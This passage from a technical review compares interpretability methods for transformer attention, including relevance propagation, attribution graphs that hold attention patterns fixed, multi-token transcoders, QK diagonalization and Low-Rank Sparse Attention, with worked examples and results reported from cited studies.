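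Recomputing the softmax also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If the score of 10 came from two feature pairs that contribute 5 each, removing either pair would lower the attention weight by only 0.007, while removing both would lower it by 0.5. Both of the small effects are correct, but judging by them alone, the head would seem to hardly depend on these pairs. Any method that changes one thing at a time has this limitation, including exact patching.

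### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with an output score and passes it backward, dividing each component's share among its inputs so that the total stays the same. Activation times gradient doesn't conserve the total, because it assigns the whole product to each of its factors. The "half rule" corrects the sum by halving the gradient at every product. For A and B, this gives the same equal split as in the head worked by hand.

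The methods differ in how they treat the attention pattern. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes AttnLRP, which has rules for passing relevance through the softmax and the query-key product, and a variant, CP-LRP, which blocks the gradient at the pattern. RelP, which Arora and colleagues used, also freezes the pattern, along with the normalisation factors and the sigmoid factor in the MLP's activation function. It applies the half rule where an MLP layer multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

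Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on the agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues, using Llama 3.1 8B. RelP did better in almost every setting and used one backward pass instead of ten, but it did not help for residual stream SAEs. About 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's performance on the task. They also report that RelP was the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared test for methods that locate circuits.

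So a method that leaves out query and key effects outperformed one that includes them. This does not establish that those effects are small, because RelP changes several things at once and the agreement tasks hardly test where a head attends. The two sentences in each pair have the same structure and differ only in the subject's number. A feature that marks the start of a relative clause may help a head attend to the subject, but if it is equally active in both sentences, $a' - a$ is zero and both methods assign it zero effect.

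The faithfulness test has the same limitation, because it replaces features outside the circuit with their averages, and a feature that is equally active in every sentence already equals its average. The head therefore keeps attending to the subject even if the circuit omits the feature that makes it do so. Arora and colleagues report that their findings also hold when they set $a'$ to zero in the attribution. Their main test of those circuits still used averages, but they also ran a version that sets the excluded nodes to zero, which does switch off such features.

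Chen and colleagues hold the pattern fixed but still give credit to queries and keys. They divide each head's credit among the positions according to what each supplied, then split each position's share equally among the query, key and value. The query and key portions go to earlier components in proportion to their contributions to the attention score. On 100 "John and Mary" prompts in GPT-2 small, the method recovered connections that earlier research had established by patching. S-inhibition heads, which steer name movers away from the repeated name, always appeared among the name movers' query-side sources, with a median rank of 1. They appeared among the key-side sources in 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10.

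This is good evidence that the method can identify which of a head's inputs a connection uses, at least for whole heads. However, the equal split is a convention, and the credit a component receives is not a prediction of the effect of removing it. Chen and colleagues found that first-layer components received high credit even on control prompts without the task.

### Gradients compared with a fixed pattern

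With a fixed attention pattern, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input, apart from biases and errors. This no longer holds when gradients also flow through the pattern. In the head worked by hand, with A and B active, V contributes 1.76 to the target, which is the whole input apart from the bias. Activation times gradient also gives 0.42 each to A and B, for a total of 2.60. The extra 0.84 counts part of V's contribution a second time, because A and B determine how much of V's information reaches the target.

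Gradients are therefore better suited to finding candidates than to dividing up an activation. They can identify features such as C that affect the output only through attention, with little more computation than running the model. Kramár and colleagues recommend then patching the top candidates for real, which removes false positives and gives the correct effect on that prompt. This still misses components that the gradient ranked too low, so the researchers also patch random subsets of the rest to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

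## Holding attention patterns fixed: transcoder circuits and attribution graphs

A gradient taken through the softmax can reveal a feature that directs attention, but the contributions it gives no longer add up to the target's input. Most researchers who build circuits from transcoder features have preferred edges that do add up, so they record each head's attention pattern on one prompt, treat it as a constant, and trace only what the heads copy. Dunefsky and colleagues did this in June 2024, and Ge and colleagues used the same method to build the linear graph in the first step of their analysis. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues applied it to a commercial model, and many later researchers have adopted their version.

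### An edge through one head

Take a target feature at position $i$, in a layer after the head. Its encoder vector $e_t$ forms a dot product with the residual stream, to which the head has added $h_i$. The head therefore contributes

$$e_t \cdot h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\; e_t^{T} W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Each position $j$ supplies one term of this sum. Dunefsky and colleagues move the OV matrices to the target's side by defining $p = (W_O W_V)^{T} e_t$, which turns the term for position $j$ into $A_{ij}\,(p \cdot x_j)$. The vector $p$ works like the encoder vector of a new feature that reads the stream before the head instead of after it. If an earlier transcoder feature $s$ is active at position $j$, its contribution to the target through this head is

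$$a_s\, A_{ij}\,(p \cdot d_s)$$

An edge between two features at the same position is the product of the activation and a fixed dot product. An edge through an attention head has a third factor, the attention weight $A_{ij}$, which changes with the prompt and is not a property of either feature.

Dunefsky and colleagues call this factor the attention score, written "score" in their formula. It multiplies the OV circuit's output directly, so it must be the weight after the softmax, which this report calls the attention pattern. The difference matters because a negative score would flip the sign of an edge, and an attention weight is never negative. They also write the factor as a function of only the residual stream vectors at the query and key positions. That would be right for a score, but it leaves out the attention weight's dependence on the other positions, which compete through the softmax.

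They then repeat the calculation with $s$ as the new target, working back towards the input. They keep only the strongest paths at each step, then merge these paths into one graph, counting shared segments once. They treat layer normalisation as a constant, which they estimate from the ratio of the vector's lengths before and after it. Heads appear in the graph as nodes, so a researcher can see which head carried a contribution.

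They fix the pattern because earlier components affect the edge through both the QK and the OV circuit, and the combined effect can be very nonlinear. They accept that this prevents them from measuring how features contribute when one head's output feeds the queries or keys of a later head. They still consider the OV circuit extremely informative on its own, because it determines what information the head takes from each token.

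For example, they interpreted a semicolon feature without reading the text it fired on. On one prompt the semicolon was token 37, and the strongest paths through attention heads led back to an opening bracket at token 31, a surname at token 35 and a year at token 36. Citations have this layout, so they could infer the feature's meaning without knowing why any head had attended to those tokens.

### The greater-than circuit

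Dunefsky and colleagues' most detailed test uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 37. Earlier research had found that MLP layer 10 (counting from zero) is important for this task and had analysed it neuron by neuron. On a single prompt, the transcoder method also gave high attributions to features in layer 10. Features in earlier layers activated them through head 1 of layer 9.

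They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". For the layer 10 features whose activations varied most across the prompts, the strongest contributions through this head came from first-layer features for two-digit numbers. They next ranked the fixed connections $p \cdot d_s$, which do not depend on the prompt, and first-layer features for two-digit numbers again came out on top. They had not quite expected this, since only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The most variable layer 10 features respond to years in a certain range, raising the scores of later years and lowering those of earlier ones.

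To test whether features describe the layer more compactly than neurons, they took the 100 most variable of each and switched off all but the top $k$. They then measured how much more probability the model gave to later years than to earlier ones. For $k$ below 24, the features did better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, apparently because it raises the scores of all years about equally, so they also report results without it. The transcoder never recovered the model's full performance, but it recovered most of it with a handful of features, and reaching the same level took many more neurons.

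The task suits a method that holds attention patterns fixed. Every prompt has the same wording, with the first year in the same place, so the head always has to read from the same position and only the number it copies changes. The comparison with neurons also covers only layer 10 and does not test the edges through attention. The analysis does not explain how head 1 finds the year.

### The local replacement model

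Ameisen and colleagues use one cross-layer transcoder to replace all of a model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single feature can therefore replace a chain of near-identical features that carry a concept from layer to layer. On one analogy prompt, the average path from the input tokens to the output was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder.

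They first ran the model with the transcoder's outputs in place of the MLPs' and let attention work as usual. In an 18-layer research model, the version with their largest transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Small errors compound from layer to layer, so this version is too inaccurate for tracing individual prompts.

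For each prompt they therefore build a local replacement model. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators constant at their values from the original model's run. At every position and layer, they also add a constant error term, which is the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction. All activations and output scores then match the original model's exactly.

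The two models match by construction, so the match is not evidence that they work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away.

The only nonlinearity left is the threshold that each feature applies to its input. In an attribution graph, whose nodes include the features active on one prompt, that input is exactly the sum of the incoming edges from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms.

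An edge may cross many layers, and on the way the information can pass through any sequence of heads. Write $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ for the recorded attention weights along one route $r$ and $U_1, \dots, U_n$ for the OV circuits of its heads. For a source that writes to a single layer, leaving out the normalisation constants, the edge is

$$a_s \sum_{r} \alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_n \; e_t^{T}\, U_n \cdots U_2\, U_1\, d_s$$

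A route with no heads contributes the dot product $e_t \cdot d_s$ and exists only when both features are at the same position. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so its edge also sums over those layers.

The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. With twelve heads per layer, information that crosses five attention layers can pass through one of the heads or skip ahead at each layer, which gives $13^5$, or about 371,000, sequences before counting the positions in between. Ameisen and colleagues add up all the routes at once, without listing them, by running one backward pass from the target that blocks the gradient at the attention patterns, the MLP outputs and the normalisation denominators.

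This shortcut discards information about which heads produced the edge. Routes with opposite signs can also cancel, and pruning may then remove the edge.

Error terms also limit the graph. They have no incoming edges, so the trace stops at them. On one example prompt, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens, and the rest started at error terms. With separate transcoders for each layer, the share traced back to input tokens was 37%.

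### The case for a fixed pattern

The main advantage of holding attention patterns fixed is an exact account of each feature's input. Fixing the patterns avoids the double counting that occurs when gradients also flow through them.

Fixing the attention pattern also keeps the polynomial degree from growing with depth. A recorded number replaces each attention score, so the only activation in each term is a value activation, and the output has degree one even after twelve attention layers in a row.

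The calculation also takes little compute. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features at each token position, so a 20-token prompt has about 2,000. Their method needs roughly one backward pass for each target, so its compute grows in proportion to the number of active features. Expanding attention scores into feature pairs would give about 10,000 products for each of the prompt's 210 pairs of positions, or 2.1 million for a single head. Ameisen and colleagues cite this quadratic growth as a drawback of explaining attention through feature pairs.

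Pruning then makes the graph small enough to study. With the default settings, it typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand before reading it.

An attribution graph can still be a useful explanation when attention patterns are held fixed. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the word's first letter in the right place, and these feed features that promote "DAG" as a whole. The attention heads carry information about each word to the end of the prompt, and the features show how the model uses it there.

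Ameisen and colleagues defend holding attention patterns fixed as the first of two steps, much as Ge and colleagues do. The second step would explain the patterns, but Ameisen and colleagues' graphs do not include it.

### What a frozen edge leaves out

In the acronym graph, "National" has hardly any influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly helps shape attention patterns, which the graph does not cover, but they did not test this. The graph can't show whether they are right, because a feature that works only through queries and keys looks the same in it as one that does nothing, and pruning is likely to remove both.

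In other cases, the position the model attends to determines its answer. On prompts about "Aunt Sally" and on multiple-choice questions, the graph correctly traces the output to the position that holds the answer, but it does not show why the model attended there rather than to another name or option. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases and consider their graphs "essentially useless" for them.

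They also say they focused on case studies where attention was not central to the computation, so the readable graphs they published don't show how often a fixed pattern is good enough. They suspect that attention is decisive on a wide variety of prompts.

Edges through attention also vary from prompt to prompt, and the variation compounds when a route passes through several heads. Attention weights of 0.5 and 0.8 in two successive heads multiply a route's strength by 0.4, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on another prompt would multiply it by 0.09. A graph that shows only an edge's final strength does not show how much of that strength comes from the attention patterns.

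One could compute the fixed part for every head and leave out the attention pattern, as Dunefsky and colleagues did for head 1 in the greater-than circuit. They already knew from the prompts that this head mattered. Ameisen and colleagues point out that doing this for every head would be useful only with some understanding of what determines where heads attend, and that it would still miss effects that depend on several heads in sequence.

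### Interventions with recorded and recomputed patterns

A researcher can test an attribution graph by changing a feature in the original model and observing the later features and the output. The researcher can either hold the attention patterns at their recorded values or let the model recompute them, and these two versions test different claims.

In the first prompt of the head worked by hand, A is active at position 2, and B and V are active at position 1. Suppose B also has a weak value path to the target, with weight 0.3. The frozen graph then has an edge of 1.76 from V, an edge of 0.88 × 0.3 = 0.26 from B, and no edge from A. The table gives the target's input, without its bias, after various changes to the prompt.

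| Change | Pattern held at recorded values | Pattern recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Remove V | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Remove B | 1.76 | 1.00 |
| Remove A | 2.03 | 1.15 |
| Add C at position 2 | 2.03 | 0.27 |

With the attention pattern fixed as recorded, every result agrees with the graph. When the head recomputes its pattern, only the result for V agrees. Removing B lowers the input by 1.03, about four times the strength of its edge, because B also attracts attention to the position that holds V. A and C also have large effects, although neither has an edge in the graph.

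Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns at their recorded values when they intervene. They change a feature's output over a range of layers, keep the MLP outputs in that range at values computed in advance, and let the model run normally after that range, except for the fixed attention patterns. They acknowledge that this test is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because it repeats the linear calculation that defined the edge. Confirmation is certain if the range ends at the layer where the target reads the residual stream.

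The test is informative mainly about indirect effects. If feature 1 excites feature 2 in the graph, feature 2 excites feature 3, and feature 3 promotes a token, then inhibiting feature 1 will almost automatically lower feature 2. Whether feature 3 also weakens and the token becomes less likely depends on the original MLPs, which the transcoder only approximates.

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 95. Its attribution graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the last-digit pathway weakened, the size pathway remained mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which ends in 8, as 9+9 does. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92, since 6+6=12. The experiment is better evidence for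 separate pathways than for any exact rule for the digits.

They also ran a broader check on 20 prompts, switching off each feature in the graph and measuring the change in later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned. This is fairly good evidence that the graph ranks effects well when attention stays fixed, but it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold if attention could change.

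In a further test, Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in both the local replacement model and the original, and applied the same perturbation to each. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew considerably over the following layers. Freezing attention can't explain this disagreement, since the patterns were frozen in both models. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalisation denominators account for much of the error in the size of the effects.

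Kamath and colleagues report a small comparison of frozen and recomputed attention on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. They changed a key-side feature in the QK circuits of selected heads and had to include roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to produce an effect. When they froze the patterns of the heads they were not steering, fewer than half as many heads produced the same effect. They suggest that later heads normally compensate by starting to attend where an earlier head has stopped, which freezing prevents.

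Freezing hid the effects of A and C in the head worked by hand, but it made an intervention more powerful in this experiment. So freezing can either understate or overstate an effect. Kamath and colleagues mention the result only in passing and leave a fuller investigation for later. The result is a count of heads on a single task, and it does not measure how much a frozen graph's edges differ from the effects of the same features when the model recomputes its attention patterns. Measuring this would require running the same feature interventions twice on a varied set of prompts, once with recorded patterns and once with recomputed ones.

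### The convention in 2026

Public software has made the method easy to adopt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Neuronpedia hosts the interactive version, and a page on the site describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

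Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used attribution graphs to study whether models plan a word before producing it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should output "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Of the Qwen-3 models whose circuits they studied (0.6 to 14 billion parameters), only the largest consistently succeeded. In its graph, features for "accountant" promote "an", partly through other features for choosing the article.

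They tested these planning features by intervening on them. Switching the features off made "an" less likely where it was correct but hardly affected prompts that call for "a", the more common article. On prompts where a model had failed, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. These effects were much weaker when they held the model's other features constant, so the planning features act partly through those other features.

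Hanna and Ameisen state that the direct effects their edges represent are exact given the model's attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and that the graph ignores how features contribute to these. They still consider the graph often useful in practice. That seems fair for the link between "accountant" and "an", since the planning features are active at the last position, where the model also chooses the article. The earlier step, from "handles financial records" to "accountant", requires information from other positions, so the frozen patterns leave more of it unexplained.

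The convention has also spread to models that process images. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for every MLP layer in the language part of Gemma-3-4B, which receives each image as 256 tokens. For each prompt, they freeze the attention patterns, normalisation factors and feature thresholds, and describe the resulting model as "locally linear around that input". They intervene on features in the version of the model that contains the transcoders, and judge the resulting predictions qualitatively.

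They do examine attention, but separately from the graph, to help label features. A feature active on an image token is hard to name, so they trace attention back through the last layers of the image encoder, using the encoder's most focused heads, and make a heat map of the image regions that contribute to the token. The map does not explain why the language model later attended to that token, which may be much of what a researcher wants to know when the question is about one detail of a picture.

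## Rebuilding attention layers from simpler parts

In their attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's MLP layers with interpretable features but kept its attention heads. If a transcoder can replace an MLP layer, a wide, sparse network might also replace an attention layer, and its parts might be simple enough that researchers could explain which positions they attend to. Since early 2025, researchers have tried several such replacements. Some reuse the original heads' attention patterns, so they can show what information moves between positions but not why. Others compute their own patterns from queries and keys, but those patterns still need to be explained.

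### Attention superposition

The main reason to replace heads is that they may not be natural units. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer has more attention behaviours than heads, so one behaviour can be spread across several heads and one head can contribute to several behaviours. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built a toy example with five known behaviours in two heads.

Superposition would complicate expanding a score into feature pairs. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that, under superposition, one head's pattern shows only part of a mechanism and can mislead because other behaviours in the same head interfere. A researcher who expands that head's score will also find pairs that serve other purposes. If each part of the layer had a single behaviour, its list of pairs might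 be much shorter.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe several attempts at Anthropic to find such parts. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

### A wide layer of low-rank heads

They began with an attention replacement layer, which has many more heads than the original layer and learns to produce the same output from the same input. During training, a penalty keeps each head's QK and OV circuits simple. The form they preferred is

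$$\big[\,\|W_{QK}\|_*\;\|W_{OV}\|_*\,\big]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

where $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the combined matrices of the two circuits. The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its separate directions.

Suppose a layer handles ten independent phrases like "keep … in mind", and each needs one connection of strength 1 in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit. With $\beta = 0.75$, putting all ten in one head makes both norms 10, for a penalty of $100^{0.75} \approx 31.6$. Ten separate heads have a penalty of 1 each, for a total of 10, so the penalty favors splitting unrelated phrases across heads. It favors keeping induction in one head, because any repeated token can lead to any continuation. A single head that matches ten tokens and copies ten directions also has a penalty of 31.6,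 but giving each of the 100 combinations its own head would raise the total to 100.

Jermyn and colleagues found heads for specific phrases and heads that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. They think poor training was the most likely cause. Running so many heads efficiently was difficult, the loss had many adjustable settings, and they had no clear measure for comparing versions. They still believe the approach could work, though not easily.

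This layer computes its own attention patterns, so a researcher could in principle use it to study how they form. At best, a head's QK circuit would have rank one, so it would compare one query-side direction with one key-side direction. That is as simple as a single feature pair, but the head would still apply a softmax to its scores.

### Moving features with existing patterns

To make progress on smaller questions, Jermyn and colleagues then trained multi-token transcoders. These use the original heads' attention patterns, so they can't explain where the heads look. Like an SAE, a multi-token transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, but between the two it moves the activations from position to position. If $f_{j,p}$ is the activation of feature $p$ at position $j$ and $A^h$ is the pattern of head $h$, the activation that arrives at position $i$ is

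$$g_{i,p} = \sum_{j \le i}\Big(\sum_h \ell_{p,h}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, f_{j,p}$$

Each feature has its own learned weights $\ell_{p,h}$, which determine how much of each head's pattern it uses. The patterns vary by prompt, but the feature always combines them with the same weights. One available pattern keeps every activation at its own position, so a feature can also describe computation at a single position.

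Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Features for induction rely mainly on known induction heads and often have nearly identical mixtures of patterns. Because patterns in the mixture can have negative weights, some features subtract the previous token's activation from the current token's. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what this is for, but compare it to edge detection in images.

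To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single head. At the same reconstruction error, the restricted versions usually had an L0 two to four times higher. Their features also seemed less coherent, and more often moved information between apparently unrelated tokens. We would expect these results if many behaviours extend over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues treat them as moderate evidence, which seems right, because a mixture of patterns is more flexible than a single pattern and might fit the output better even if most behaviours had one main head.

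Behaviours may also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors from layers 4 and 10 together and compared it with a separate SAE for each layer. At equal error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. They chose these layers for having the clearest induction heads, so the overlap between them may be larger than for a typical pair of layers. If such overlap is common, even a complete account of one layer's patterns would cover only part of a behaviour.

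### Where a head looks and what it moves

A single head that attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" copies the same information to each, which produces the wrong completions that Elhage and colleagues found. A layer could avoid these errors with two attention behaviours, each with its own condition for attending and its own information to copy. Jermyn and colleagues call this link between the condition and the copied information QK/OV coupling.

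Jermyn and colleagues looked for coupling by testing whether features work better when training accounts for how information moves. An SAE's features only have to describe the activations at each position, whereas a multi-token transcoder learns its features together with the patterns that will move them. In one comparison, the researchers moved each ordinary SAE feature through whichever head carried it most strongly in a given text. The transcoder's features looked somewhat cleaner, but the researchers considered this only weak evidence of coupling.

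In the other comparison, they trained an SAE, then kept its features fixed while training a transcoder that could assign each feature to only one head. This transcoder was much harder to interpret than one that learned its own features under the same restriction. Many of its features attended too broadly or seemed to have several meanings. Its reconstruction was somewhat better when very few features were active and the error was high, but elsewhere it was about the same or substantially worse.

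Jermyn and colleagues conclude that the QK and OV circuits are probably coupled and that researchers should study them together. If they are right, separate lists of query-key pairs and OV connections would not show which information the head copies under which conditions for attending. The derivative of the head's output pointed to the same gap.

The evidence for coupling is indirect. Both comparisons rely mostly on judgements of how interpretable the features look, and keep the original attention patterns. They suggest that knowing where information will go helps identify what is moving, but they don't test how the moving features relate to the features that produced the attention score.

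### Pairing each query feature with one key feature

Jermyn and colleagues addressed the formation of patterns more directly with a method they call QK diagonalization. It puts a head's queries through one encoder and its keys through another, and lets each query feature interact only with the key feature that has the same number. The score is then

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_p f^{Q}_{i,p}\, f^{K}_{j,p}$$

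These pairs would lie on the diagonal of a full table of pair weights, such as the one Wynroe and Sharkey masked. A softmax turns the scores into an attention pattern, and training minimises the squared difference between this pattern and the head's own. Penalties limit the activations on each side and their products.

In the simplest version, each feature has a single activation at a position, and its scores for a whole text form a matrix of rank one. If a feature's key-side activations at three positions are 1, 2 and 0, for example, every query on which the feature is active gives those positions scores in the ratio 1 : 2 : 0. A stronger query increases the differences, but no query can reverse the order. The head needs several features if different queries are to give their highest scores to different positions.

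Jermyn and colleagues could not find a version of this rank-one method that was both accurate and sparse. They wanted a normalised squared error of about 0.25 or less with L0 far below the head dimension. The head dimension is a natural benchmark because a head's score is already a sum of that many products, one for each coordinate of the query and key. A decomposition with as many active features might be easier to interpret, but it would not be shorter.

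In almost every version, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the accuracy, however many other features there were. When Jermyn and colleagues trained on a single head, the other features were usually dead or active too rarely to matter. When they trained on a whole layer and allowed features to raise or lower scores, about half of the other features contributed positive scores and half negative ones, and these contributions cancelled. Adding more features did not reduce the error at a given L0, although it normally does for an autoencoder.

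The induction features were usually interpretable and often did something more complex than match identical tokens. Some performed induction on surnames, some on syllables in words beginning with C or K, and some on words for directions.

### Architecture or training

Jermyn and colleagues suggest that the problem could come from either the architecture or the training. They suspect the architecture, because a reasonable number of rank-one pairs may not be able to reproduce how attention patterns form. Adding more features didn't help, which supports this view.

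Induction is also unusually easy to split into one-to-one pairs of query and key features. The query feature "this token is Harry" matches the key feature "the previous token was Harry". Every other word can have its own pair in the same way, and few pairs need to be active at once. Other behaviours may not divide this way. In Wynroe and Sharkey's dictionary for GPT-2 small, the average query feature kept about eight key partners in each head. Their rebuilt patterns worked reasonably well with 14 to 20 active features on each side, so sparsity alone is probably not the obstacle. But they used a smaller model and a different loss, and their main test was less demanding.

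The cancelling features suggest a problem with training. Removing them would have lowered the sparsity penalty without noticeably increasing the error, so training had failed to reach a better solution available in the same architecture. Jermyn and colleagues found this puzzling, and had been working seriously on the method for only a short time.

The squared error may also have favoured induction. Missing one attention weight of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the error, whereas missing a hundred weights of 0.01 adds only 0.01 in total. Squared error therefore rewards features that produce sharp attention, as induction often does, much more than features that spread attention widely. This doesn't explain why so much error remained, and the results don't show whether the cause was a limit of rank-one pairs or a failure to train them properly.

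Jermyn and colleagues planned to study higher-rank features next. Each of these has a short vector of activations on the query side and another on the key side, and its score is the dot product of the two. One such feature could match many different words and so cover much of induction, but researchers would still have to explain the small query-key comparison inside it. Later in 2025, Kamath and colleagues instead expressed attention scores in terms of features from existing dictionaries.

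### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He and colleagues, a group at Fudan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute that includes several of the researchers behind the Othello-GPT and GPT-2 small studies, took a route closer to the attention replacement layer. Their Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads, here called units. Each one reads a single direction from the residual stream and writes a single direction back to it. Its activation at position $i$ is

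$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_V \cdot x_j)$$

where $w_V$ is the direction it reads and $A$ is its own attention pattern. It then adds $z_i$ times its output direction to the stream. At each position, only the units with the largest activations contribute to the output.

He and colleagues call the individual terms in this sum the *z* pattern. Each term combines how strongly the unit attends to an earlier position with how much it reads there. If the attention pattern is held constant, an earlier feature $s$ at position $j$ contributes $a_s A_{ij}(w_V \cdot d_s)$ to the unit, which is the same three-part edge as before. But the target is now a node inside the attention layer, so an edge no longer has to combine every route through the heads.

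They trained Lorsa on every layer of Pythia-160M and of Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger open model from Meta, using 800 million tokens for each.

| For each attention layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters, original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
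| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

To compare interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe a unit from its strongest examples and then predict its behaviour on other texts. In 24 comparisons with SAEs trained on the same attention outputs in Pythia, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six, lower in three, and about the same in 15. Most Lorsa units and most SAE features were inactive. The measure favours descriptions that a language model can infer from short examples, which may be why both kinds of dictionary scored lower in deeper layers.

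The units often correspond to finer parts of known behaviours. In Llama, given "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. In the conference version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also identify units that perform induction on characters instead of whole tokens.

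Lorsa provides further evidence of attention superposition. For each unit in Pythia, He and colleagues estimated how much each original head contributed to its output, then counted the heads needed to account for 90% of it. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest three or more. These figures come from an appendix, and their share of units spread across heads is twice what the main text reports. They suggest that superposition is common but that many behaviours belong mainly to one head.

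### How Lorsa forms its scores

Lorsa's units compute their own attention patterns, as ordinary heads do, rather than inheriting the model's. Their query and key vectors have as many dimensions as those of the original heads, 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. To limit the number of parameters, He and colleagues make groups of 64 or 128 units share one set of query and key weights, so every unit in a group has the same pattern. They note that such a group is almost identical to an original head, except that only a few of its value directions contribute at a time.

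Lorsa therefore simplifies almost only the OV circuit. He and colleagues would have preferred one-dimensional queries and keys too, but performance fell sharply when they used fewer dimensions than the original heads, or fewer sets of query and key weights than the layer had heads. They suggest that some attention behaviours may need a multidimensional QK circuit, as induction does when it has to match many possible previous tokens. This fits Jermyn and colleagues' suspicion about rank-one pairs, although Lorsa limits the number of dimensions, not the number of active features.

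He and colleagues also tested whether Lorsa needed its own query and key weights. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the attention output unexplained when these weights were trained from random values, 11.2% when they were trained starting from the model's weights, and 12.4% when they were fixed at the model's weights. He and colleagues conclude that training adds information that the original weights lack. But the gain is only about one percentage point, so the reconstruction is almost as good with the model's own attention patterns.

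The similar results from random and copied weights show another limit of Lorsa, which is trained only to reproduce the layer's output. Nothing requires its attention patterns to match the model's. When several positions supply similar information, a unit can divide its attention among them in many ways and produce nearly the same output. An accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a unit attends to a position for the same reason the model does.

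To explain a unit's attention pattern in terms of SAE features, He and colleagues remove a feature from the queries or the keys, recompute the pattern, and measure the change with the KL divergence. Because the pattern includes the softmax, this measurement includes the feature's effect on competing positions, which expanding a single score leaves out.

One unit in Pythia performs induction for the word "you". The query-side features that most affect its attention identify the current token as a word such as "thank" or "with". On the key side, some features identify "you" itself and others identify the word before it. Two original induction heads produce almost all the unit's output in nearly equal parts, so expanding the score of either head would have given only part of the explanation. But He and colleagues rank features by the largest change they cause anywhere in a million tokens, so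 a feature that strongly affects attention once can rank above one that has a moderate effect on most of the unit's activations.

### Replacing both kinds of layer

Lorsa's output consists of features, so researchers can combine it with transcoders to replace every attention and MLP layer. He et al. tried this on a two-layer language model. They followed Ge et al. in multiplying features through the QK circuit to find the strongest pairs. This produced a clear graph of induction, but the model was too limited to show much else.

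In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the combination to a version of Leela Chess Zero, which treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens. Three chess players rated how consistently the features activated, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa units 3.73 and the original MLP neurons 2.05. The Lorsa units might have been easier to interpret if the players had seen the *z* patterns.

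To build a graph, Lin and colleagues do not calculate edges from weights. They remove an active feature's contribution from the residual stream, let the rest of the model run, and measure the relative change in each later feature:

$$\frac{a_t' - a_t}{a_t}$$

where $a_t$ and $a_t'$ are the later feature's activations before and after the removal. The model recomputes its attention patterns, so an edge can include effects through queries and keys, mixed with effects on what the heads copy, as in a sparse feature circuit.

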